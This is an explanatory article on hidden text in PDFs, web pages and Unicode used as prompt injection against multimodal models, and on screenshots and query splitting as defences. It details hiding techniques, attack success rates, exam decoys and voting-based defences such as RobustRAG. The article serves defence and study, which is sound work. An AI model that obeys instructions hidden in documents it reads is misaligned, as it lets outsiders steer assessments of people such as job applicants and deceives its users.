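# Screenshots and query splitting as defences against hidden text in documents read by multimodal AI models

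## How hidden text reaches a multimodal model

Hidden text is text in a file that software can extract but a human reader does not notice. It matters for multimodal models (language models that accept images, and sometimes sound, as well as text) because people now give these models CVs, research papers, exam sheets and web pages to read. A hidden instruction can act as a prompt injection, which is an instruction placed in material a model was only meant to read, so that the model follows it. Users have two simple countermeasures. They can give the model a page screenshot, an image of the page as a person sees it, instead of the file. They can also use query splitting, which means dividing a document or task into parts that the model handles in separate calls.

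The Eclectic Light Company's *Hiding text in PDFs* (2026), a post on a blog about Mac software, uses a page from an app's help book that contains three copies of a short request asking an AI reviewer for a favourable verdict. One copy is white on a white area, another lies beneath a picture, and the third is in one-point type. A reader who opens the page in a PDF viewer sees the help text, the picture and, at the bottom right, a faint line segment, which is the only visible trace of the one-point copy. A text extractor, which collects the characters in a file regardless of how they look, returns the help text and all three copies of the request.

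A model that works from the extractor's output therefore receives the request as if it were part of the manual. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) ran common tools on PDFs containing invisible instructions. Every tool that took its text from the PDF source passed the instructions on as standard text.

Shekhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *DoPE*, have a compact notation for this. Let R(D) be the page that a document D shows when rendered, and P(D) the text that a program parses out of it. If D is the clean document and D′ the version with hidden text, then

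R(D′) = R(D), but P(D′) ≠ P(D).

The render-parse gap is the difference between what a document shows on screen and what a program extracts from it. Ideally, adding hidden text would leave the document's appearance exactly the same. In practice it can leave small traces, such as the faint line in the help book, but readers must not notice them. Shekhar and colleagues, who hide text in exam papers, tested whether readers could tell. Twelve graduate students compared 120 pairs of clean and altered documents and picked out the altered one 51.3% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

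P needs a more careful definition than R because different parsers can extract different text from the same file. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) built 25 one-page test files, each isolating one way that displayed and extracted text can differ, and ran them through 16 PDF-processing programs. Ten of these could both display a page and extract its text, and none extracted text that matched its own display on all 25 files. Adobe Acrobat, the most consistent, had mismatches on 9 files, and the open-source library PDFium had them on 22. Liu and Ming therefore define the parsed text relative to a particular extractor. They call it sound if it contains no claim that matters to the task and that the visible page lacks or contradicts, and complete if it omits no visible claim whose absence would change the outcome. An added hidden sentence violates soundness, and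 text that replaces what the page shows can violate both conditions.

The PDF format was designed before anyone gave PDFs to language models, and it handles displaying text and extracting text separately. A page stores character codes together with drawing commands. To display a code, the viewer looks up its outline in the font. To extract it, a program looks it up in a separate table that maps codes to Unicode, the standard numbering of letters and symbols. If that table is missing, the program uses the names of the letter shapes, or the raw code if those are missing too. Liu and Ming point out that the separate extraction path exists for search and accessibility, and that the PDF standard does not require the extracted text to match the displayed text.

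### What each way of hiding leaves in the file

Most methods of hiding text leave the words intact and change only a property that controls how they look. The counts in the last column come from Liu and Ming's ten programs that both display documents and extract their text.

| Way of hiding text in a PDF | What the reader sees | What stays in the file | Programs that return the text |
|---|---|---|---|
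| Type in the background colour | Blank space | The words and a colour value | 9 of 10 |
| Tiny type | Nothing, or a faint stroke | The words and a near-zero size | 10 of 10 |
| Zero opacity | Blank space | The words and a transparency setting | 10 of 10 |
| Placement off the page | Nothing | The words and coordinates outside the visible area | 3 of 10 |
| Invisible layer | Nothing | The words, in a layer marked as off | 6 of 10 |
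| Remapped font | Ordinary text | Character codes whose Unicode entries differ from the shapes drawn | 7 of 10 |

The low figure for off-page text offers little reassurance. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, found that the widely used extractor pdftotext drops text beyond a page's outermost boundary and text in a switched-off layer, while ChatGPT could still read both. PyPDF and PDFMiner, two libraries that extract text without displaying anything, returned the hidden words in all of Liu and Ming's test files in this family. A user who checks a file with one extractor may therefore not see the same text the model receives.

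Text on a web page can be hidden in much the same ways. Murray lists style rules that can switch an HTML element off, make it transparent, move it far outside the window or stack an image over it. The words remain in the page's source, so whether they reach a model depends on whether the software around the model reads the source or the page as displayed.

Remapped fonts can make extracted text differ from displayed text without any invisible text on the page or extra words in the file. A character code that draws an R is extracted as an A, so a search for concealed passages finds nothing. Liu and Ming describe a related divergence in which the letters are correct but their order changes. In a two-column layout, the reader goes across the rows, while some extractors follow the order in which the file stores the fragments, down one column and then the other. Six items that a reader takes as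 A B C D E F are then extracted as A C E B D F. This render-parse gap involves no hidden text and can arise without ill intent, because the storage order often reflects only how a program generated the file.

Invisible Unicode characters are part of a document's text, not its layout, so copying a passage into a chat window can copy them too. One block of the Unicode standard, originally meant for tagging languages and now largely deprecated, duplicates the printable ASCII characters (the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation). Most fonts and interfaces don't display these duplicates, as Microsoft (2026) explains, but any program that receives the text receives them too. Other schemes encode letters as strings of zero-width characters, which take up no room on the screen.

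Converting a document to plain text keeps the hidden words but discards the signs that they were hidden. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) centre their argument in *CrackedPDFs* on this loss. Flattening a PDF can remove coordinates, drawing modes and font evidence, leaving a later security filter with only the content to judge by. Content is a poor guide to whether text was hidden. Murray's paper prints several injected instructions in plain view as examples, so a filter that looked only for suspicious sentences in the extracted text would flag the paper even though it hides nothing.

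### Reaching the model and steering it

A model does not always follow a hidden instruction that reaches it. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models, all released in 2025 or earlier, on trivia questions in which invisible Unicode characters called for a different answer, and collected 8,308 outputs. With no hint that hidden text was present and no tool for running code, no model gave the hidden answer more than 1.1% of the time. With a code tool but still no hint, the rate was between 0 and 11%. It reached 98 to 100% for the most susceptible combinations, but only when the model had the tool and the prompt also contained decoding instructions. An attacker who controls only the document cannot normally supply those instructions.

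Instructions hidden in a PDF as ordinary words succeed much more often than those written in invisible characters. The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tested hidden instructions on leading models shortly before their 2026 submission deadline, and *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates above 80% for most of the models. The two tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but a likely reason for the gap is that an extractor turns hidden PDF text into words the model can read directly, whereas the model has to decode invisible characters before it can act on them.

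Hidden text can also work without any instruction. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used CVs from the recruiting company hireEZ in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), and found that more than 90% of the hidden passages contained no explicit instruction. These passages were data, such as invented experience or lists of skills in the background colour, meant to be counted with the visible entries. Zhang and colleagues call this prompt injection too, but under the narrower definition used here it is only hidden text. The difference matters for defence because training a model to refuse embedded commands does not address a hidden claim that an applicant knows Python, which contains no command.

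### Two settings

In one setting, an outsider hides text to steer a model that will judge the document. Examples are the applicant with the invisible skill list and the researcher who plants a request for praise in a paper. Murray traces the idea to March 2023, when a researcher named Riedl put white text on a personal web page that caused Microsoft's Bing chatbot to return false information. In May 2026, a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers 84,250 reais over a filing that contained instructions to an AI on how to assess the case, written in white on a white background, as the Lithuanian outlet Lrytas reported in *Nematomas sakinys PDF faile gali apgauti DI* (2026). The outsider usually has no access to the model. Zhang and colleagues assume an applicant who knows that employers screen by machine but cannot see or query the system that a given employer uses.

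In the other setting, a teacher or conference organiser hides the text to block or reveal AI use that the rules forbid. Shekhar and colleagues use decoys, which are hidden alternative versions of the questions, written to lead a model to a recognisable wrong answer. For a multiple-choice item, they keep the options and rewrite the hidden question so that one wrong option becomes correct. For a true-or-false item, they hide a statement with the opposite truth value. A student who uploads the file and copies the output hands in the answer to the decoy instead of the visible question. Students who paste only the visible words into a chat window avoid some of the effect, but not all.

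ICML's organisers used hidden text to mark reviews written with language models. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, drew two at random for each submitted paper, and hid an instruction in the PDF to include both in any review. They then acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use language models.

Conference organisers and authors use the same technique to hide prompts in papers, and people mistake one's prompts for the other's. The computer scientist Sören Auer found a hidden prompt in a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS after converting the PDF to a Word document. He initially rejected the paper because he believed its authors had planted the prompt, but NeurIPS had hidden it. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), Auer withdrew the flag after finding hidden prompts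 in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss them online. Another machine-learning conference, ICML, forbids authors to inject prompts but does not penalise a paper whose hidden prompt is meant only to detect reviewers' use of AI.

Whom a countermeasure works against depends on the setting. Whoever gives the document to the model decides whether to send the file or a picture of it. A recruiter who sends page screenshots is guarding against text hidden by applicants. A student who does the same with an exam sheet is the AI user the hidden text was meant to stop or expose, so effective screenshots work against the teacher.

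### What the measures count

Suppose a recruiter receives 110 CVs, and 10 of them contain a hidden instruction. A detector flags 8 of those 10 and also 3 of the 100 clean ones. Its detection rate, the share of doctored CVs it flags, is 8/10, or 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of clean CVs it flags, is 3/100, or 3%. If the recruiter's model reads each of the 10 doctored CVs once and carries out the hidden instruction in 4 of them, the attack success rate is 4/10, or 40%. This rate measures the model's behaviour and doesn't depend on the detector.

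How much a 3% false-positive rate matters depends on how rare hidden text is. If only 10 of 1,000 CVs contained it, the same detector would flag 8 of those 10 applicants and about 30 innocent ones.

Suppose a teacher hides decoys in an exam and gives it to 110 students, 10 of whom copy their answers from an AI. The teacher's check flags 8 of the 10 and 3 of the other 100. The rates are again 80% and 3%, but "detection" now means identifying students who used AI. All 110 exam files contain hidden text, so a perfect detector of hidden text would flag every file and would not help the teacher identify who cheated.

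Shekhar and colleagues compute their version from a score for each submission,

C = (1/n) Σ wᵢmᵢ,

where n is the number of questions, mᵢ (from 0 to 1) is how closely answer i matches its decoy, and wᵢ is a weight, also from 0 to 1, that depends on the answer's length. They flag a submission when C reaches a threshold, which they set at 0.6. With five multiple-choice questions and all weights at 1, a student who gives the decoy answer four times scores 0.8 and is over the line; one who stumbles on a single decoy by honest error scores 0.2.

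Searches for hidden text raise false alarms on harmless files with odd contents. Microsoft's first filter for invisible characters in email kept reacting to the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, because Unicode builds them from the same characters that attackers use. The refined filter then picked up a phishing campaign that used invisible characters to break up words such as "funding" and get past spam filters. The campaign sent more than a million messages a day at its peak, but a sample of them contained no instructions to any AI.

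A false alarm in a check for AI use wrongly accuses a person. ICML's design makes a coincidental match very unlikely, because any given pair of phrases had less than a one in ten billion chance of being selected. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review by a reviewer bound by the no-AI rule at 0.0001. People also inspected every flagged review, in case the reviewer had only been reporting the hidden instruction. The check flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. Its detection rate can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many reviewers broke the rule and edited the phrases out, or used a model that didn't follow the hidden instruction.

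Shekhar and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the share of answered questions on which the model gives the decoy answer, so a teacher wants a high value, whereas a recruiter wants a low one. They separately measure a prevention rate, the share of attempts in which the model refuses or produces something unusable. If the model refuses the whole exam, the student gets no help from it, but the teacher has no decoy answers to find.

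## What page images and splitting can remove in principle

A page screenshot removes any hidden text that leaves the page's appearance exactly unchanged. This follows from how software handles documents and doesn't require an experiment to establish. A model that receives only the picture of a doctored page receives R(D′), which in this case equals R(D), the picture of the original page. The model gets the same pixels whether or not anyone tampered with the file, so its answer cannot depend on the hidden text, however readily it follows instructions. The argument fails if the two pictures differ, even in a few pixels that no reader notices.

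### Hidden text by the marks it leaves

A page screenshot removes all undrawn text, meaning text that leaves no mark on the page. This includes zero-opacity text, text beyond the page's edge, text in a switched-off layer and invisible Unicode characters. PDF also has drawing modes that put no ink on the page. Liu and Ming describe one that neither fills nor outlines the letters, and another that uses their outlines only as a mask for later drawing. Text underneath an opaque picture also counts as undrawn here. So do white letters on an exactly white background, because they produce the same pixels as blank paper.

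A screenshot also closes render-parse gaps that involve no hidden text. If a font has been remapped, for example, the model receives the letter shapes that the reader sees, without the file's misleading Unicode table.

Faint or tiny text does leave marks, and software can read them better than people can. Murray found that Tesseract, a common character-recognition program, could read letters that differed from a white background by one step out of 255 in each colour channel. Murray's detector therefore blurs low-contrast regions before it reads them. Multimodal models vary. According to *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), instructions drawn in almost the colour of the page stopped working on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 but still worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

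*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) tested the effect of type size by drawing 1,000 harmful requests as black text on white images in twelve font sizes and telling four models to follow them. At 6 pixels, GPT-4o complied with 0.3% of the requests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 1.2%, but Mistral-Large-3 complied with 15.0% and the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B with 23.9%. At 10 pixels the rates were 6.4%, 21.6%, 73.5% and 43.1%, in the same order, and larger type added little. The requests were the same at every size, so the rates at 6 pixels were probably lower because the text was harder to read. Halving the contrast of 20-pixel type changed the rates by about three percentage points at most. However, black type at half contrast is grey type that anyone can read, so this result is weak evidence about near-white text.

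Whether tiny text survives a screenshot therefore depends on the resolution of the picture. A typographic point is 1/72 of an inch, so

size in pixels = size in points × dots per inch / 72.

One-point type, like the smallest copy of the request in the help-book page described earlier, is 1.3 pixels high at 96 dots per inch, 4.2 at 300 and 8.3 at 600. An eight-point footnote is 10.7 pixels high at 96. Based on these figures, a recruiter who wants to remove the tiny text but keep the footnotes should choose the lowest resolution at which the model can still read the footnotes. The thresholds come from four models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer models may well read smaller type.

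Overlooked text is visible on the page, but the reader misses it through inattention. For example, an ordinary sentence in the appendix of a long contract can be an instruction to a model. A screenshot includes that sentence in full, along with any words that someone has placed inside a photograph or chart.

All this assumes that the picture shows the page as a reader sees it. Murray's detector deliberately enlarges the page boundary and switches on every layer before rendering, to expose off-page and layered text for inspection. A picture made with those settings would deliver the hidden text to the model. The model must also receive only the picture. Liu and Ming tested their 25 kinds of doctored file on the web version of Gemini. None affected its answers when the documents had one, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 did at 120 pages, probably because the service had switched from page images to extracted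 text without telling the user.

### Three procedures that involve an image

People may describe any of three methods as "converting the document to images", but the methods treat hidden text differently. A page screenshot gives the model a picture of the rendered page. Re-rendered text is the extractor's output drawn as a new image. In character recognition, a program reads a picture of the rendered page and gives the model the result as text.

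| Hidden text | Page screenshot | Re-rendered text | Character recognition, returned as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undrawn | Absent | Legible in the new image | Absent |
| Faint or tiny | Possibly legible to the model | Legible in the new image | Ordinary text, if the program can read it |
| Overlooked | Legible | Legible | Ordinary text |

The procedure in the middle column looks odd as a defence, because the model still sees the hidden text. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) propose exactly this procedure in *Render Before Reading*, under the name Pictionary, with no filtering or rewriting. The extractor discards colour, size and position before the text is drawn, so a sentence that was white in the PDF comes out black, in the same type as everything around it. A person who looked at the new image would also see it at once.

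Any protection must then come from the model treating an image differently from typed text. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to training. Developers teach models to follow instructions almost entirely with written examples, while images appear in training mostly as things to describe or answer questions about. When a typed instruction conflicted with one shown in an image, all six models they tested favoured the typed one, by factors between 2 and 300. Zhang and colleagues state that the method does not protect against attacks that arrive as images.

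Re-rendering makes sense for agents, systems in which a model reads emails, search results and database replies through software tools, because much of that material arrives as a string of characters with no page to screenshot. A PDF already has pages, and re-rendering loses the advantage of using them directly.

Re-rendering also does nothing in principle about hidden text that contains no instruction, because a model that is less likely to follow instructions in images may still treat the claims in them as true. It would show the invented skills in the hireEZ résumés in clear black type, where the model could count them, whereas a screenshot would omit them if they were not drawn on the page.

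Character recognition removes undrawn text for the same reason a screenshot does. Thienpreecha and Subramanian warn that a detector relying on it alone may miss hidden content in the PDF's objects, but missing that content is an advantage in a program that prepares text for a model. However, if the program can read near-white letters, as Tesseract could, the model receives them as ordinary typed words, with no sign that they were faint. Any reluctance the model has about obeying instructions in images then no longer applies. Font, colour, resolution and scanning errors also affect what the program reads.

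A tool's name is not enough to identify which procedure it uses. Docling and Unstructured are document converters that can work from page images, but Liu and Ming ran both in text mode. Docling passed on text that did not match the visible page for 18 of the 25 test files, and Unstructured did so for 17.

### What splitting separates

Splitting changes which parts of a task the model handles in the same call as the hidden text, but it doesn't delete any text. Which parts share that call depends on what the user splits.

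If a user makes one call per question and includes the whole document each time, every call also contains the hidden text. If the user instead makes one call per page or passage, a hidden instruction reaches only the call that contains its page or passage. A third approach separates reading from deciding. One model reads the untrusted document and reports on it, and another, which never sees the document, chooses what to do.

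Suppose a model has to assess each of the 20 items on a form, and a single hidden instruction near item 7 tells it to favour every answer. Suppose also that the model obeys a hidden instruction 60% of the time when a call contains one. If one call handles the whole form, the model obeys for either all 20 items or none, so the instruction affects 12 assessments on average. If each call contains only one item, 19 of the calls don't include the instruction, and the average falls to 0.6. If the user makes 20 calls but attaches the whole form to each, the average goes back to 12.

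Now suppose that every item has its own instruction beside it. Each of the 20 separate calls then contains an item and the instruction aimed at it, so the average is 12 again. Splitting has not lowered the average, and it helps someone who needs only one success. In a single call, there was a 40% chance that the model would ignore every instruction. If the 20 calls are independent, the chance that it ignores the instruction in all of them is 0.4²⁰, or about one in 90 million. Exam decoys of the kind described earlier fit this case, because each question has its own decoy.

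The programmer Simon Willison first proposed separating reading from deciding, which he called the dual-LLM pattern. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) summarises it as a privileged model that plans and issues tool calls without reading untrusted data, and a quarantined model that reads the data and can only return values. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two can work together. The quarantined model finds an email address, for example, and stores it under a variable name. The privileged model then writes a command that uses the variable. Ordinary software fills in the value just before the command runs, so words hidden in the document never enter the privileged model's prompt.

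Splitting the query this way blocks an injected command to send a file or make a payment, but it doesn't ensure that the report on the document is true. In the formal analysis of *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an injection can't add a tool call to the plan, but it can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. In one of the paper's examples, an agent with access to private notes drafts a reply. The injection makes the quarantined model copy the notes into the reply, which the agent then sends as planned. A stricter version labels everything computed from the notes as private and refuses to send it. This stops the leak but also blocks harmless replies that draw on the same notes.

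This trade-off is a poor one for assessments, because the answer is their only output. An applicant who hides text in a CV wants a better score, not an extra tool call. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note in their case study of résumé screening that hidden text can still make the quarantined model falsely report many years of experience.

### Combining isolated answers

A user who splits one document or several usually has to combine the results, and that step can undo the separation. If each call returns free text and another model reads all of it, one of the replies can pass an instruction to that model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues address this in their map-reduce pattern. In the map step, an isolated model with no dangerous tools processes each item. The reduce step can combine the results without a language model, using an operation that a few corrupted inputs cannot sway much, such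 as a vote. It can also use a model if software first checks that every result has a harmless form, such as a number.

Their example is an assistant that looks for invoices among a user's files and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model call checks each file and answers only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly classed as an invoice and sent, but it cannot make the assistant read or send anything else.

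Splitting the query protects job applicants from each other. When all the résumés share one prompt, one of them can contain hidden text telling the model to disregard everyone who worked for a particular company. If each résumé gets its own call, which returns a score or a few fixed fields, hidden text can affect only its own résumé's entry. It can still push that entry up the ranking. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues observe that, in a similar design, a particularly good-looking résumé would do the same. That comparison should reassure the other applicants more than the recruiter, who can check the claims in a good-looking résumé but cannot see the hidden text.

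Product reviews are a more favourable case. The pattern turns each review into ticks against fixed categories such as price or ease of use. A doctored review can tick every category, but the product has the many other reviews needed to outvote it.

How much redundancy is a matter of arithmetic. Let several isolated parts vote on the same question. Without an attack, the leading answer gets a votes and the runner-up gets b. An attacker then captures m parts. The most damage a captured part can do is to switch its vote from the leader to the runner-up, which shortens the lead by two. After m such switches the leader has a − m votes and the runner-up b + m, so the leader still wins if

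a − m > b + m, that is, if a − b > 2m.

If ten parts vote 7 to 3, the lead is 4. Capturing one of the seven makes the vote 6 to 4, and the answer stands. Capturing two makes it a 5 to 5 tie. If all ten parts agree, the answer stands with four parts captured, and a fifth produces a tie.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, built a defence called RobustRAG on this idea. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means looking up passages, for instance with a search engine, and adding them to the model's prompt. RobustRAG divides the passages into groups, asks the model the same question about each group separately and combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions it takes a majority vote. When an attacker injects m passages, they push m clean ones out of the search results, and Xiang and colleagues require a lead of more than m among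 the clean passages that remain. This matches the 2m lead in the original count, because the leader can lose m votes with the displaced passages and the runner-up can gain m from the injected ones. Text hidden in part of a document is an edit to an existing passage, which they treat as a removal followed by an injection.

Written answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "the highest mountain is Everest" are different strings. RobustRAG handles this in two ways. The first extracts keywords from each isolated answer, counts each word once per answer, drops the rare ones and asks the model to answer again from the remaining keywords alone. With ten usable answers and the settings for short questions, a word has to appear in at least two of them, so a false name from a single poisoned passage is dropped before the model answers again. The second adds up the probabilities that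 each group gives to the next word. No group can add more than 1 to any word's total, which limits the influence of a group the attacker controls.

Xiang and colleagues tested this with ten search results per question, one of them corrupted. Without an attack, the open model Llama-2-7B scored 79% with the usual method and 78% with the vote on multiple-choice questions about current events. They could certify the answer to 69% of the questions, meaning that it would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in one passage. The guarantee covered far fewer questions when the answers were short written ones. On those, the keyword method scored 71% with Mistral-7B, with 38% certified. Actual injections on short-answer questions succeeded 97% of the time against an undefended Llama-2 and 12% of the time against the keyword method, which is far less often than the guarantee allows for.

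Biographies, which need several sentences of connected text, lost the most quality. With no attack, the quality score on Mistral-7B fell from 78.4 out of 100 to 64.8 with the keyword method and to 71.2 with the gentler setting of the probability method.

Larger groups recover some of the loss because each call has more evidence. With three passages per group instead of one, a seven-point drop on one set of questions disappeared. But larger groups also mean fewer votes. Ten passages in groups of three make four groups, and even if all four would otherwise agree, the vote can withstand only one captured group.

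*ReliabilityRAG* (2025), by Shen, Imana and colleagues, including three of RobustRAG's designers, reports a later test. They gave GPT-4o-mini ten passages per question and placed an injection in either the passage the search engine ranked first or the one it ranked last. Each cell below gives the score without a defence, then the score with RobustRAG's keyword method. The first two columns are percentages of correct answers and the third is a quality score out of 100.

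| Condition | Current events | General questions | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 77 → 71 | 66.6 → 60.4 | 81 → 61.2 |
| Injection in the first passage | 49 → 68 | 31.2 → 57.6 | 65.6 → 60.4 |
| Injection in the last passage | 64 → 70 | 41 → 59.4 | 9.8 → 61.4 |

For questions with short answers, losing about six points on clean material is easy to accept in exchange for gains of up to 26 under attack. For biographies, the benefit depends on where the injection appears. RobustRAG improved the score when the injection was in the last passage, but when it was in the first, the defence lowered the score more than the attack did. Shen and colleagues attribute the losses to information lost when a method reduces text to keywords or word probabilities.

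Their alternative uses the isolated answers only to filter the passages. A second model checks each pair of answers for contradictions, an algorithm picks the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, and a final call reads those passages together. Without an attack, this scored 76, 66 and 80.1, almost as high as with no defence. However, it relies on the injected claim contradicting another answer, so an invented skill that no other page mentions would pass.

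*Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) reports less encouraging results for isolation itself. It replays an attack that plants a single document against a defence of RobustRAG's type, on three sets of questions with 100 targets each. The attack succeeded in 43%, 39% and 20% of cases, although nobody had tuned it against this defence. These figures are consistent with the certified results, which cover only questions where the clean answers agree by a wide enough margin, but they suggest that many questions lack that margin. The test did not measure accuracy without an attack, so it cannot show how much accuracy is lost in exchange for this partial protection.

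### Where a vote has nothing to count

Splitting the 20-item form item by item produces answers to 20 different questions, so each question gets only one vote. The largest possible lead is therefore 1, but surviving even one captured part requires a lead of more than 2. Repeating the call for an item ten times produces ten votes but no independent evidence, because all ten calls contain the same hidden text.

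Splitting a long document by page has a related problem. Suppose a recruiter's model looks for an applicant's years of experience in a ten-page file, and only page 2 gives the figure. RobustRAG lets the model answer "I don't know" for a page and doesn't count those answers, so nine pages would normally drop out of the vote. If hidden text on page 6 supplies a different figure, the vote is tied at one each. Xiang and colleagues note that a robust answer is possible only if the useful clean passages outnumber the malicious ones. A single document rarely repeats its important facts often enough for this, whereas ten search results on the same question frequently do.

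Other judgements need evidence from several places. A reviewer has to compare the method on page 3 of a paper with the results on page 9, and a recruiter may notice that two jobs on different pages overlap. No isolated call receives both passages, so there may be no correct answers for a majority vote to select. Xiang and colleagues leave questions of this kind to future work and suggest breaking them into simpler ones, each answerable from a single passage. That may suit a factual question with two steps. HotpotQA, where the single-document attack succeeded in 39% of cases, consists of such questions. But the attack succeeded slightly more often on Natural Questions, where one passage usually contains the answer, so the need to combine evidence cannot be the only weakness.

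An assessor can instead have each call fill in fixed fields and let a final step compare them. This keeps free text, including any injected instructions, out of the final step, but it limits the comparison to fields chosen in advance. If the form has no field for the dates of each job, the overlap goes unnoticed. Even with that field, hidden text on either page can still supply a false date.

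## Experiments with exams and papers that carry hidden text

If a page screenshot removes hidden text, a check that depends on that text should fail when students or reviewers send pictures instead of files. Query splitting should weaken the check far less, because each question keeps its own decoy. DoPE, the exam system described earlier, provides the most direct test of both predictions. Shekhar and colleagues measured how often it detected AI use when students applied each countermeasure and when they applied neither. Their two figures for screenshots contradict each other, but other details of the experiment help show which is more likely to be right.

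### Decoys in 1,826 exams

Shekhar and colleagues assembled 1,826 exams with 21,468 questions, about two thirds of them from public question sets and the rest from open university courses. They produced the exams as PDFs and web pages and made 8,130 doctored versions. An average exam has 12 questions on two pages. Five sixths of the questions are multiple-choice or true-or-false, and the rest require long written answers. For these longer questions, the hidden decoy changes the focus. For example, if the visible question asks about the economic effects of the Industrial Revolution and the decoy asks about its social effects, an essay on living conditions that never mentions wages suggests a response to the decoy.

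Researchers uploaded whole exams to GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and asked each model for all the answers at once. Newer models have since replaced all four.

DoPE can put a decoy into a file in three ways. It can add the decoy as hidden text beside the question, remap the font so that text extraction turns the visible question into the decoy, or lay a picture of the original question over the decoy's text. The full system combines all three, and Shekhar and colleagues also tested them separately and in pairs.

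| Layers in the file | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Overlay only | 69.8% | 16.7% |
| Hidden text only | 74.3% | 14.2% |
| Hidden text and overlay | 78.6% | 13.4% |
| Font remapping only | 86.2% | 10.1% |
| Font remapping and overlay | 88.1% | 9.8% |
| Hidden text and font remapping | 89.4% | 9.3% |
| All three | 91.4% | 8.7% |

Font remapping accounts for most of the effect, and adding the other two layers gains only 5.2 points. Shekhar and colleagues suspect that many models already give less weight to invisible text. The overlay may do worst because a multimodal model can sometimes read the original question in the image, but they did not test this.

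The false-positive rate in the last column halves as detection improves, which is puzzling. Honest students see the same page in every version, and according to the paper, the versions share the same decoys and, unless stated otherwise, a single threshold for flagging. Honest answers should therefore match the decoys equally often in every row. The threshold or the sample of honest submissions may have changed from row to row, but the paper reports neither change.

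Results also varied by model and question type. With hidden text and an overlay, the two GPT models followed the decoys on 89 to 95% of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and on every long answer. The Claude models followed nearly all the multiple-choice decoys but only about 61% of the true-or-false ones. Ordinary detectors that judge only the writing caught roughly 70 to 83% of the AI-written long answers and do not work on multiple-choice answers.

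These detailed results average 90.7% for hidden text with an overlay and 86.8% for hidden text with font remapping, if every model and question type counts equally. In the comparison of layers, the ranking reverses, with 78.6% for the overlay combination and 89.4% for font remapping. A difference of a few points between versions of DoPE therefore deserves little weight.

Shekhar and colleagues also report 96.3% prevention, an average of each model's best result with hidden text and font remapping. The rate was 100% for GPT-5.1, 98.1% for GPT-4o and 93.6% for each Claude model. Hidden text alone averaged 63.2%. A teacher cannot expect both 96.3% prevention and 91.4% detection from the same exam, because a model that refuses to answer gives no decoy answers. Refusals account for 17 of the 47 missed cases in the paper's error analysis.

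### How the score treats AI users and honest students

DoPE scores each answer by how closely it matches the decoy and flags a submission if the weighted average is 0.6 or more. On a multiple-choice question, the correct option scores 0, the decoy's option scores 1 and other wrong options fall in between. For long answers, software searches for telltale phrases and passes unclear cases, 12.4% of the total, to GPT-5.1. In a check on 300 long answers by non-native English speakers, GPT-5.1's verdict matched that of the majority of three experts 91.3% of the time.

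To see how the countermeasures should affect this score, suppose an exam has 20 equally weighted questions. The model gives the decoy answer to 90% of the questions whose decoys reach it and answers every other question correctly.

| What the student sends to the model | Decoy answers, on average | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole file | 18 of 20 | 0.90 |
| Ten questions from the file and ten as screenshots | 9 of 20 | 0.45 |
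| Each question separately, with its decoy | 18 of 20 | 0.90 |
| Screenshots of every page | 0 of 20 | 0 |

Splitting leaves the score at 0.90, while screenshots of only half the questions are enough to bring it below 0.6.

Honest students' answers don't depend on what their classmates send to a model, so a countermeasure lowers the detection rate without changing the false-positive rate. The false-positive rate rises if the teacher responds by lowering the threshold. A threshold of 0.45 would catch the student who used ten screenshots, but it would also flag every honest student who scores between 0.45 and 0.6.

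Honest students reach such scores only by doing badly. A correct answer adds nothing to the score, so the score cannot exceed the share of questions a student gets wrong. Someone who answers 14 of 20 correctly scores 0.30 at most. To be flagged, an honest student must miss at least 12 of the 20, mostly with answers close to the decoys. This is more likely on true-or-false questions, because the only wrong answer is also the decoy's answer. Of the 41 false positives in the error analysis, 25 were coincidental choices of the decoy's answer, 10 came from shared technical vocabulary and 6 from common misconceptions.

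A false-positive rate of 8.7% is therefore surprisingly high. Perhaps many of the honest submissions had wrong answers to most of the questions. The rate may instead be the share of individual honest answers that matched their decoys, in which case whole exams would be falsely flagged much less often. If each honest answer had an independent 8.7% chance of matching its decoy, 12 matches in 20 would practically never happen. The paper defines detection by submission but doesn't describe the honest submissions well enough to show which explanation is right.

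### The two countermeasures in DoPE's own test

An appendix to DoPE gives results for both countermeasures, which added about 30 seconds (screenshots) and three minutes (splitting) to a 20-question exam.

| How the student queried the model | Detection rate | Change in points | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 91.4% | – | 8.7% |
| Screenshots | 2.3% | −9.1 | 10.4% |
| Query splitting | 84.7% | −6.7 | 9.8% |

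The screenshot row lists a detection rate of 2.3% and a fall of 9.1 points from 91.4%, which are inconsistent. They would agree if the rate were 82.3% or the fall were 89.1 points, so either figure may be missing an 8. The row therefore doesn't show whether screenshots reduced detection slightly or almost eliminated it.

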